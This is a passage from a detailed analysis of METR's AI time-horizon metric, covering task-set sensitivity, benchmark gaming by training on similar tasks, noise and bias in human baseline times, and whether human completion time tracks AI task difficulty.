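Barry attributes the drop almost entirely to gains on the four RE-Bench tasks, which add up to fewer than three whole tasks. All four are eight hours long, near the end of the suite, so passing them raises the curve where it has the least data.

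The evidence suggests that Opus 4.6 can do the RE-Bench tasks and that its scores are not the result of contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench material. Barry thinks the scores are legitimate. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other problems that, like those in RE-Bench, ask for something to be made as good or as fast as possible. The 7-hour and 12-hour estimates both come from defensible sets of tasks and lie inside the published interval, so the lower figure is not a correction of the higher one.

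The choice of tasks strongly affects claims that progress has sped up. On all tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 2.4 times Opus 4.5's, which is roughly five hours. On private tasks alone, the ratio is only about 1.4, assuming that excluding the public tasks changes Opus 4.5's horizon by no more than the usual 10 percent. Four problems of one type therefore account for a large part of the apparent jump in ten weeks.

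### Fourteen tasks, and whether the metric is easy to game

*How to game the METR plot* criticized the small number of tasks in December 2025, before models were passing most of the longest ones. It focused on the 14 original tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its example, passed about 60 percent of the tasks between one and two hours, but METR put the model's horizon at 59 minutes because it passed none of the six between two and four hours. Most of those six came from capture-the-flag contests, which are exercises in breaking into computer systems. The author suspects that Anthropic had limited training in this area for safety reasons, which would mean that a cybersecurity policy lowered the model's result on a general measure of ability.

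According to the post, a company could exploit this. The HCAST paper describes the subject of every task, and most tasks in this range are security contests or machine-learning engineering. A company could buy or generate similar exercises and train its models on them to raise their horizon. It might also do so without thinking of METR, since AI companies want these skills anyway.

If only the 14 tasks counted, an agent that went from seven passes to nine would raise its pass rate from 50 to 64 percent, which would multiply its horizon by 2.3 at a slope of 0.7. The effect is smaller in the actual fit, which includes all the other tasks, but it doesn't disappear. A commenter under the post pointed out that Opus 4.5 had about twice the horizon of GPT-5, though it averaged 75 percent across the suite and GPT-5 averaged 70. If all tasks counted equally, that five-point difference would be eight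 or nine tasks out of 170.

The replies show that the long-run trend is more reliable than the individual figures. One commenter re-estimated the horizons with a local regression, much like Barry's LOESS curve, and found somewhat wider intervals but a similar overall trend. A METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still found exponential growth. Fourteen tasks therefore do not account for a trend that began with two-second tasks in 2019, but they have much more influence on the growth measured within 2025, which interested many readers.

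Barry's comparison of public and private tasks is partly reassuring about gaming. If companies had trained directly on the published tasks, horizons should generally have fallen when Barry left those tasks out, but for most models the 50 percent horizon barely moved. However, the comparison can't detect the method that the December post describes. Although the private tasks' instructions and solutions are secret, their subjects are public, so training on similar exercises would raise scores on both public and private tasks.

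METR largely concedes this problem in its note on limitations. Any task that a program can score can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating ability on real work, METR would have to build more realistic exercises than the ones AI companies train on, which it says is hard. There is no public evidence that a company has set out to raise its models' horizon. The more likely distortion is unintended, with models improving fastest on the kinds of task in the suite. A longer horizon then reflects a real skill, but a narrower one than one might infer from the number of hours.

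### Claude Mythos 5 and the missing upper bound

In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release without running the full procedure. Instead, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks, some of them in AI research and development. It wanted a quick upper bound on the model's ability. If the model failed most of these tasks, its ability had to be below the level they required.

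The test produced no such bound. Mythos 5 generally did better than the early version of Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a bound by testing alone. Kinniment and colleagues reported results on much longer tasks that November.

METR still concluded that the results were consistent with an advance roughly in line with the existing trend, and that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research on leading projects lasting several weeks. The 38 tasks only weakly support the first conclusion, because results that can't set an upper limit on the model's ability are also consistent with an advance well beyond the trend. METR also had some information from Anthropic that pointed to the existing trend.

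The second conclusion is better supported because of the kinds of mistakes the model made. Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, open-ended research problem, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Such errors would do more damage over a project of several weeks than on a task of a few hours. This is a judgment about the model's weaknesses, though, and METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer to make a more confident one.

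### What a lower bound still establishes

When an agent passes most of the longest tasks, the results rule out short horizons much more firmly than long ones. For example, an agent might pass four of the five 16-hour tasks discussed earlier, again with a slope of 0.6. An agent with a true horizon of four hours would have a 30 percent chance of passing each task, and would pass four or more only about 3 percent of the time. An agent with a true horizon of 1,000 hours would have a 92 percent chance on each, but would still fail at least one about a third of the time.

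A lower bound is enough to show that a forecast was too low. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours. By March she considered her software forecasts much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally. In May METR reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview, which is above her 15-hour figure. The bottom of the interval, 8.5 hours, is below it, so even this comparison relies partly on the estimate.

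The lower end of Mythos Preview's interval also limits how slow recent progress can have been. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, has a horizon of one hour on the enlarged suite. If Mythos Preview, announced about 14 months later, has a horizon of only 8.5 hours, the bottom of its interval, then the horizon doubled three times, or once every four and a half months. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was also at the top of its own interval, 1 hour 46 minutes, the doubling time rises to about six months. Even with both errors making progress look faster than it was, the doubling time on these tasks is shorter than the original seven months. How much shorter depends on the upper end of Mythos Preview's interval, which the suite does not determine.

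Safety decisions often require an upper bound on a model's ability. A lower bound can show that a model is capable enough to call for precautions, but a developer needs an upper bound to argue that a model is still too weak to be dangerous. For the strongest models of spring 2026, METR's longest tasks no longer provided one.

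## How human completion times are measured, and what errors in them do

An error in a task's human time can change an agent's horizon even when the agent's performance stays the same. A constant error leaves the doubling time unchanged, but an error that varies with task length can distort it. The newest models' horizons depend on the longest tasks, and METR has measured human times for very few of these.

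### How METR times people

METR found most of its baseliners through its employees' professional networks. According to Witkin's critical essay *Against the METR graph* (January 2026), about 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, for $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Everyone who completed a task earned a bonus equal to half their hourly pay for the average time people had spent on it. The fastest person earned a further bonus equal to their full hourly pay for that average time.

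Baseliners generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. It recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating, and discarded attempts in which someone used forbidden AI tools.

The procedure for the shortest and longest tasks in the suite differed from the usual one. METR staff did each of the short SWAA items three or four times, in a web app whose timer started only after they had read the general instructions. The ordinary setup adds seconds or tens of seconds, which would make up most of the measured time on a two-second task. On RE-Bench, at the long end, people tried to get the best score they could and were allowed to use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

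Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, or three or four on average for each task with a measured time. Kwa and colleagues take the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times because people's times differ by multiples, such as half or twice as long. The geometric mean also predicted AI performance better than the ordinary average, which would make the task times about 25 percent longer.

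METR leaves out failed attempts for two reasons. It would need many more attempts to work out how people's chance of success grows with the time they spend, and many people failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. Some lacked the expertise for the task, and others got bored or were interrupted. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess or give up early on a hard task, because they could earn more by moving on to another.

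### Tasks without a measured time

If nobody completes a task, or nobody attempts it, a researcher estimates how long it would take a person, sometimes with an expert's help. The estimate may draw on the times of similar tasks or on trial runs by people checking that the task worked.

Most of the longest tasks have only estimated human completion times. METR had measured times for 6 of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more in the original suite, and for 5 of the 31 in the larger TH1.1 suite. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it enlarged the suite. Cotra gives the use of estimated times as one reason not to take Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon literally.

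METR paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task, so measured times above eight hours are unlikely. A person who needed twenty hours would normally have stopped long before finishing. The five measured tasks may well be the five RE-Bench problems, whose length is set at eight hours because that was the time limit. If so, METR never timed anyone from start to finish on any of the suite's long tasks.

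Cost explains much of this. If half of attempts succeed, getting three successful attempts at a 16-hour task takes about six people and up to 96 paid hours, which costs $4,800 to $9,600 before bonuses. Thomas Kwa, commenting on abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), said that METR had made as few tasks as it could while keeping the error bars acceptable, and had already spent over $150,000. The much longer tasks of November 2026 raised the same problem, and Kinniment and colleagues describe their estimates for those tasks in an appendix.

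### How noisy the times are

In METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, Barry measured how far the time from a single attempt tends to be from a task's true length. The true length is unknown, so he took tasks with several successful attempts and used the geometric mean of those attempts' times instead. For researchers' estimates, he compared the estimate with the later measured time on tasks that had both.

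About 80 percent of single attempts are within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80 percent of estimates within a factor of four. The errors roughly follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of 0.78 for one attempt and 1.05 for an estimate. Averaging *n* attempts divides the first figure by √*n*, which gives:

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation of its logarithm | 80 percent are within a factor of |
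|---|---|---|
| One successful attempt | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Three successful attempts | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| Researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

A task that a researcher estimates will take 16 hours could easily take 4 hours or 64. The error may be larger still for the longest tasks, because Barry could check estimates only on tasks that somebody had completed, and a task nobody has completed is probably harder to judge.

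### Why the longest times are probably too long

Random errors make some times too long and others too short, but among the tasks with the longest estimates, overestimates outnumber underestimates. Suppose a suite has 40 tasks that really take four hours and 10 that really take 16. One estimate in ten is four times too long, one in ten is four times too short, and the rest are right. Twelve tasks then have an estimate of 16 hours, but four of them really take four hours. None of the twelve estimates is too short, because the suite has no 64-hour tasks. The geometric mean of the twelve true lengths is about 10 hours.

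An agent that can do four-hour tasks therefore gets credit for some tasks rated at 16 hours, which lengthens its measured horizon if that horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks. For weaker models, overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out, because the suite has plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than their horizons.

Noise in the time estimates also flattens the fitted curve, because it weakens the measured relationship between task length and success. As when failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, this lengthens the strongest models' 50 percent horizons and shortens nearly all 80 percent horizons. If a ten-hour task has an estimate of one hour, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on an easy task, and the 80 percent horizon is very sensitive to such failures.

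### Two attempts to correct for the noise

Barry's simpler check lowers every human time above eight hours to eight. This reduces recent models' 50 percent horizons by 10 to 15 percent, which would leave Opus 4.6 at a little over 10 hours, and affects older models less. Some horizons still exceed eight hours, so a few greatly exaggerated times can't be the main reason those horizons are so long.

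However, the cap also lowers the times assigned to tasks that really do take 20 hours, and it doesn't correct a six-hour estimate for a two-hour task.

Barry's other check is simulation-extrapolation, usually called SIMEX. Nobody can remove the noise from the existing times, but it is easy to add more and see what happens to the horizon. The steps are:

1. Take the noise already in the data from the figures above, with a variance of 0.78²/*n* for a task with *n* successful attempts and 1.05² for an estimate. Barry assumed no noise in the SWAA times.
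2. Add random noise with *λ* times that variance. At *λ* = 1 the extra noise is as large as the noise already there. Make 200 altered datasets for each value of *λ* and compute the horizon from each.
3. Fit a curve to the way the horizon grows with added noise:

$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{k\lambda}$$

4. Follow the curve back to *λ* = −1, where the added noise exactly cancels the existing noise. The corrected horizon is *h*(0) × *e*^(−*k*).

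With METR's usual logistic curve, the correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 36 percent, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. That implies a *k* of about 0.45, so doubling the noise would lengthen the horizon by 57 percent on average, to almost 19 hours.

The last step is the weakest because it extends the curve into a region where there can't be any data. The simulations also vary widely. Adding as much noise as the data already contain increased Opus 4.6's horizon by anywhere from 0 to 150 percent, so Barry can't rule out a true reduction of between 0 and 60 percent. SIMEX also assumes that errors are random, so adding noise won't reveal whether researchers consistently overestimate or underestimate long tasks.

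Barry repeated the correction with several of the alternative curves, and with the private tasks alone:

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | Uncorrected, all tasks | Corrected, all tasks | Corrected, private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic, own slope | 12 h | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with reliability ceiling | 11 h 15 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
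| Logistic with shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

On the private tasks, the correction to METR's usual curve was 26 percent, so 25 to 40 percent is a fair summary of the correction for Opus 4.6. The four curves differ by almost four hours before the correction and by about one hour after it. The shared slope hardly changes, probably because it comes from all models together, so noise in a few long tasks can't flatten it.

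So the two corrections overlap, because both mostly undo the same flattening. Someone who has already lowered 12 hours to 8 because of the shape of the curve shouldn't take off another third for noisy human times.

The correction changes the long-run trend only modestly. Noise had no substantial effect on 50 percent horizons before Opus 4.5, so the correction lowers only the last few points. With a corrected horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, Opus 4.6 is about 6.8 doublings above GPT-4 instead of 7.5, so the doubling time over those three years would be about 10 percent longer. The apparent acceleration in late 2025 and early 2026 would shrink by more, because the correction applies to one end of a much shorter period.

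### What leaving out failures does

Dropping failed attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two people finish a task in two and four hours, and a third is still stuck after eight. METR's method takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, which is √8 hours, or about 2 hours 50 minutes. But the third person needs more than eight hours, and even if they had finished a minute later, the geometric mean of all three times would be about four hours. Survival analysis can include unfinished attempts, and METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that using it would increase the measured lengths.

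The bias is probably largest for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeed. Kwa and colleagues fitted the usual curve to the baseliners' own attempts, counting failures. People paid for up to eight hours should have had a horizon of about eight hours, but the result was an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. It still shows how much METR's task lengths depend on ignoring failures.

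ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (29 November 2026), put the failures back in, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. This increase is about as large as Barry's noise correction, which lowers horizons. If both applied in full to Opus 4.6, they would almost cancel out, leaving a horizon of 10 or 11 hours.

Whether failed human attempts belong in the calculation depends on what "human time" means. If it means the time a task takes someone who is able to do it, a security expert who gives up on a machine-learning problem is irrelevant. But leaving that person out makes the task look too easy if human time means the time a typical hired professional would need. METR's choice is closer to the first definition. It also gives shorter horizons, so it doesn't favor the models.

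ErnestScribbler also carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results, which METR's bootstrap does not do. This widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14 percent, even though the times may be wrong by a factor of three. Independent errors on a couple of hundred tasks mostly average out, and the intervals were already very wide.

Errors in the same direction don't average out. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Barry's figure for single attempts gives a similar factor of about 2.2 (*e*^0.78).

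The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues had similarly found that multiplying every task length by a random factor barely changed the projected trend.

ErnestScribbler suggests a bias that couldn't be tested with the available data. METR tries to match people to tasks, so stronger baseliners may have worked on the harder ones. Their times would be shorter than an average baseliner's, mainly on long tasks. This would understate recent models' horizons relative to those of older models, making progress look slower than it was. Counting only successful attempts could have a similar effect, because only the best people finish very hard tasks. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check. Since each baseliner attempted about four tasks, records of who attempted which tasks might be enough to tell whether a short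 time reflects a fast person or a short task.

### Newcomers and people who know the code

A larger difference than any of these appears when the person already knows the project. Kwa and colleagues took real problems from one of METR's own code repositories and compared the maintainers, the staff who look after that code, with outside contractors from the baseliner pool. Four problems have times for both:

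| Problem | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Correct the weights in a bootstrap | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| Second part of a two-part problem | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Write simple comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

The contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The maintainers also graded the results, and one contractor's bootstrap correction still needed changes before they could use it.

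METR tested three AI models from 2024 on the same problems, and their success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times predicted. The maintainers' times predicted success poorly. None of the models wrote the comments successfully in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer did it in under five minutes. However, the contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context of the project.

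The differences in the last column are more informative than the ratios, because they all fall between 64 and 93 minutes, whether the job took the maintainer 5 minutes or 20. This looks like a fixed amount of time spent getting oriented, rather than a slowdown that multiplies the time for every task by ten. Four problems are a very small sample, but Kwa and colleagues found consistent evidence when they watched recordings of 50 baselines. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

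SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made of real software bugs, shows the same pattern. Its human times are estimates for an engineer who has already spent a few hours with the code. METR's baseliners had not done this. They tried four of the bugs listed as taking under 15 minutes and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The geometric mean of their times is 33 minutes, while the midpoint of the listed range is about 4. On two bugs listed at one to four hours, the baseliners took between two and three hours, which is within the listed range.

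A fixed amount of time added to every task distorts the trend, because it lengthens short tasks by a larger factor than long ones. When Kwa and colleagues calculated horizons from the SWE-bench times, Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, had a horizon of 50 seconds, compared with more than 6 minutes on METR's tasks. For o1, from late 2024, the horizon was 51 minutes on SWE-bench and 39 minutes on METR's tasks. The doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench and 143 days on METR's tasks for 2024 models. The tasks also differ, so the human times may not explain the whole gap, but Kwa and colleagues think they explain some of it.

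The choice of whom to time can therefore affect the doubling time far more than ErnestScribbler's 10 percent suggests. That reanalysis only varied how one group's attempts were treated. It didn't replace newcomers with people who know the code, which would shorten the measured times for easy tasks most and probably make growth look faster.

### Witkin's case against the baselines

Witkin uses the comparison with maintainers to argue that the human times are much too long, and that METR therefore exaggerates how well AI can replace software engineers. A task that Opus 4.5 sometimes completes might take a baseliner five hours but an engineer with the right background only one.

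METR largely accepts this. Its web page says its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs because baseliners lack context, which is why it makes the comparison with new hires and freelancers. The times are reasonable for that comparison, but headlines about tasks that take "humans" five hours usually leave out the qualification.

Witkin also objects that three people per task, recruited through METR's contacts, can't represent all software engineers. Kwa and colleagues agree that their baseliners are unusual, but think they are probably more skilled than the average engineer, which would make the measured times too short. Their lack of context makes the times longer, and no one has measured which effect is larger across the suite.

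The objection to hourly pay is weaker. Witkin argues that people who earn more by taking longer will take longer, and that only the fastest get the speed bonus. Suppose a baseliner earns $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average. An extra hour earns another $80 but puts a $320 speed bonus at risk. If another task is available, the baseliner could earn the same $80 there while making progress toward another bonus, so working slowly raises earnings only when there is no other work. METR saw signs of the opposite problem, with people giving up early to move on. A reader of Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, suggested turning the claim into a prediction about differently paid baseliners and testing it. Witkin agreed to consider this but did not commit to it.

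Witkin's claim that the errors are uneven matters more for the trend. He expects specialists to save the most time on long tasks, while very short tasks can't get much shorter. Using specialists' times would then reduce the measured length of long tasks, shrink recent horizons and lengthen the doubling time. The results from the maintainers and the SWE-bench bugs suggest the reverse, since knowing the code helped most on short jobs. But none of those jobs took more than about three hours, and knowing a codebase differs from knowing a field. A specialist in graphics processors might well finish METR's eight-hour graphics task in two hours.

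METR replies in its note on limitations that the longest tasks in the suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with length would have little effect on the long-run doubling time. A factor of 10,000 is 13 doublings, and halving the times of the longest tasks removes only one of them. The note includes a caveat from Tom Cunningham, a colleague at METR, that because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the acceleration seen in 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon on TH1.1 rose from one hour to 5.3, or 2.4 doublings. If the long tasks took half as long as estimated, and this halved Opus 4.5's horizon, the doubling time over those months would be 6.4 months instead of 3.7.

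Witkin also predicted that proper confidence intervals for the human times would be enormous, and for single tasks they are. But the November reanalysis shows that random error in these times only slightly widens the confidence intervals for the models' horizons.

Witkin went too far in the discussion under the essay by saying that the graph should not change anyone's views, beyond confirming that AI is getting better at software engineering. The largest gap in the comparison with maintainers was a factor of 18. If METR overestimated the human times for long tasks by that much but timed every short task correctly, Opus 4.6's horizon would be about 40 minutes, still ten times GPT-4's, and the doubling time would be about 11 months. That would make recent progress far less dramatic, but the error would have to be much larger on long tasks than on short ones, and the few direct comparisons suggest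 the opposite.

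## Whether human time tracks difficulty evenly

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* uses the example of a calculator doing multiplication to show how this could fail. People take longer as the numbers get longer, but the calculator gets every answer right until the result no longer fits on its display, so human time doesn't predict its success up to that point. AI agents are less extreme, but Barry ends METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) by calling human time "a very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, and ranks this among the largest uncertainties in the metric.

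In their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian tested the assumption that human time tracks difficulty evenly. They asked whether human time predicts an AI's success at all and, separately, whether equal ratios of human time mean equal gains, so that a tenfold longer horizon represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale. Human time could predict success well overall even if equal ratios did not mean equal gains.

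### Letting difficulty rise unevenly

In METR's formula, the logarithm of an agent's odds falls in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian replace the straight line with a flexible curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\,f(\log_2 t)$$

Here *α* is the AI's ability, and the function *f* converts human time into difficulty. Each AI has its own *α*, but all share *β* and *f*. If *f* is a straight line, the model is the shared-slope logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian use a spline for *f*, which can rise steeply in some places and hardly at all in others but never falls.

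This version still treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Their second statistical model, an item-response model, gives each task its own difficulty *θ*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\theta,\qquad \theta=f(\log_2 t)+\text{family effect}+\text{task effect}$$

The family effect makes related tasks, such as METR's two crosswords, harder or easier together. The task effect covers differences specific to a single task. Both average zero, so *f* still gives the average difficulty at each length. The statistical model also allows for similarity between an agent's repeated runs on a task. The fitting procedure estimates the difficulties from the results of all the AI models, refits *f* to those difficulties, and repeats both steps. The horizon then comes from averaging the success rate over the range of difficulties a new task of a given length might have.

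In the cross-validation described earlier, the item-response model beat the shared-slope logistic curve on all twelve scores, as the spline did. For most individual AI models, the improvement is too small to rule out chance, so the evidence comes mainly from all 26 combined.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

The fitted *f* is close to a straight line over most of the suite's range, but it is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability is therefore enough to raise an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, requires a much larger gain.

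Under the item-response model, an AI with a 15-minute horizon has only a slightly higher predicted success rate than one with a 4-minute horizon at every task length Nguyen and Fithian plot, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. Similar ratios between horizons elsewhere on the scale correspond to much larger differences in success rate.

The leading AI models crossed this flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, as time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 39 minutes for o1. It barely affects the horizons of the strongest models, but it does affect any trend line that starts with GPT-4.

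One plausible cause is the time people spend getting oriented, which makes up much of METR's shorter baselines. An AI reads the instructions in seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to understand a task and three minutes to do it, METR counts it as a 13-minute task, though it may be no harder for an AI than a task that takes a person three minutes in total.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated the difficulty of METR's original 170 tasks from AI results alone, then compared it with human time. A straight-line fit between difficulty and the logarithm of human time explained 81 percent of the variation in their data. Because the difficulty estimates didn't use human times, this is good evidence that time predicts difficulty over the whole range. The result is consistent with the flat stretch, which covers fewer than four of the nearly 17 doublings between one second and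 30 hours.

The wide range of task lengths also makes the fit look better than it is for the tasks that matter now. METR found that a straight line relating human time to AI models' average success rate explained 83 percent of the variation in success. A commenter under *How to game the METR plot* repeated the calculation without the single-step SWAA items and got 51 percent. Kwa replied that narrowing the range always has this effect. If every task in a suite took 47 minutes, human time could explain none of the variation, however well it predicted difficulty in general. The slope hardly changed when the short items were removed, with average success still falling by seven or eight percentage points each time human time doubled. Above one minute, success therefore still falls at about the same rate as tasks get longer, but human time leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

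### What the horizon adds to plain accuracy

*How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon may add little to an ordinary benchmark score. Its author recovered the exponential trend from each AI model's overall accuracy and the list of task lengths, assuming a slope of 0.7 for every model, without using data on which tasks each model had passed.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, found that each additional six percentage points of score correspond to about one doubling of the horizon. This follows from how METR built the suite, with task lengths spread fairly evenly across nearly 17 doublings. When an agent's horizon doubles, its curve moves one doubling to the right, and the agent gains about one seventeenth of the tasks, or 6 percent.

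Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores strengthen the case. These scores, the *α* in their item-response model, have no unit of time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them with two constants, one for the starting point and one for the step size, and compared the results with the logarithms of METR's horizons. The two matched almost exactly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's horizons were closer to these ability scores than to the horizons from their own item-response model.

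When every AI attempts the same tasks, its estimated ability in this kind of statistical model depends mostly on how many it passes. So the critique is right that the horizon adds little information to the total score when comparing AIs on a fixed suite.

It goes too far in suggesting that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the fitted curve. A METR employee replied that the trend arises because the suite's task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and scores on it have risen at a roughly constant rate. The rise in scores is a finding about AI progress, and if they had stalled for a year, the horizon would have stalled too.

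Using human times also makes the horizon less sensitive than accuracy to the mix of tasks. If METR adds a hundred very long tasks, every AI model's percentage score falls, but its horizon should stay about the same. This works only because AI models mostly fail the longer tasks. A 50 percent horizon would make no sense for a model that reached the same accuracy by failing short tasks and passing long ones.

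METR's fit does not account for the flat stretch between 3 and 30 minutes, so METR's published horizons are spaced like ability scores. A tenfold increase in the published horizon means roughly the same gain in ability in this range as anywhere else. However, the published horizons are less accurate in this range about which tasks an AI can do half the time. Nguyen and Fithian's horizons predict success from task length better but are less evenly spaced as a measure of ability. Nguyen and Fithian suggest publishing the curve for *f* alongside the horizons, especially as METR adds longer tasks, because *f* could bend again beyond one day.

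Equal steps in *α* are equal steps in the odds of passing METR's tasks, but they may not be equal gains in anything people care about. Lewis argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal units, and that hours are a particularly bad candidate. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress in AI before it. Lewis also suggests that the exponential trend may come from people rather than machines, because the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. This is a strong argument against reading a doubled horizon as doubled capability, but it doesn't undermine the narrower claim that AI agents can now do tasks that take people much longer than the tasks agents could do before.

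### Tasks of equal length differ widely

Even where average difficulty rises evenly with human time, single tasks can be much easier or harder than the average for their length. Repeated runs show this most directly. An agent's runs on a task all pass or all fail 83 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent if the runs were independent. Even the 60 percent figure is high because many tasks are far shorter or longer than the agent's horizon.

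The difference is clearest for tasks near the horizon. Suppose an agent makes six runs on each of a set of two-hour tasks and passes half of the runs overall. If it had a 50 percent chance of passing any run on any task, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3 percent of the tasks. If it always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest, all six runs would have the same result on every task.

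Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites a measurement on METR's data showing that an agent has an even chance of passing four runs out of four on tasks only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary horizon. With a slope of 0.8, this means that at the ordinary horizon the agent has about a one in three chance of passing all four runs, compared with one in sixteen if each run were an independent coin flip.

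This spread also weakens a common conclusion drawn from METR's curves, that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. If an agent had a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human time, doubling a task's length would square the agent's chance of success. Some analysts drew the conclusion because METR's curves fall more slowly than this on long tasks. Zhao proves that a curve with a slope of 1 or less can't establish it. A mixture of tasks, each with its own fixed failure rate, can produce exactly the same curve, because most successes at long lengths come from the tasks with low failure rates.

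If a model failed at a fixed rate per minute of human time, it would be as likely to pass a task twice as to pass a task of twice the length once. For the five frontier models in METR's original data, Zhao found that passing twice was more likely, under assumptions that the data can't check. This held even for runs from different batches, so faults that affect a whole batch are unlikely to explain it. Either failures become more likely as a task goes on, or human time measures difficulty only loosely. Telling these explanations apart would require testing the same task at several lengths. On TH1.1, the result also depends on whether the human times were measured or estimated.

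Nobody has found a simple property that explains which tasks are unusually hard for their length. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* examined how various factors correlate with difficulty and found little or no support for any of its hypotheses. Its author attributes this mostly to limits in the data and method.

### Typical tasks and random tasks

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Moss estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23. A ten-minute task can therefore be as hard as an average 47-minute task, or occasionally as hard as an average task of nearly four hours.

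Some of this spread comes from errors in the human times, which Moss treated as exact. A rough correction, using Barry's estimates of those errors, is to subtract the error variance. This lowers the factor of 4.7 to about 4.4 for tasks with three successful baselines and to about 3.1 for tasks with only a researcher's estimate, so most of the spread appears to be real.

The spread is what separates Moss's two versions of the 80 percent horizon, one for a typical task (of average difficulty for its length) and one for a random task. Consider an agent with a two-hour horizon and a slope of 1 on tasks of average difficulty. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that half of the tasks at each length are 4.7 times harder than average, in equivalent length, and half are 4.7 times easier:

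| Human time | Typical task | Easier half | Harder half | Random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 50% | 82% | 18% | 50% |
| 30 min | 80% | 95% | 46% | 70% |
| 15 min | 89% | 97% | 63% | 80% |

The 50 percent horizon is two hours both for a task of typical difficulty and for one picked at random, because the gains on easy tasks and the losses on hard ones cancel at that length. At 30 minutes, the success rate on a typical task is 80 percent, so an easier task can add at most 20 percentage points, while a harder one can subtract far more. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 30 minutes for a typical task but 15 minutes for a random one.

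Moss's gap is roughly a factor of ten or more, much larger than the factor of two in this example. In Moss's model, difficulty follows a bell curve, so some tasks are far harder than those in the table. Tasks also differ in how sharply they separate strong AI models from weak ones, which probably widens the gap further.

The random-task definition is the right one for estimating how often an agent will succeed on work of a given length. METR's published 80 percent horizons are already close to that definition, so they do not need correcting by the factor of ten.

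The choice of definition hardly affects the rate of progress, because it shifts every AI model's 80 percent horizon by a similar factor. If growth stays exponential, Moss expects the typical-task version to reach one month in February 2029 and the random-task version to reach it 20 months later, in October 2030, after another four or five doublings.

### Where human time predicts poorly

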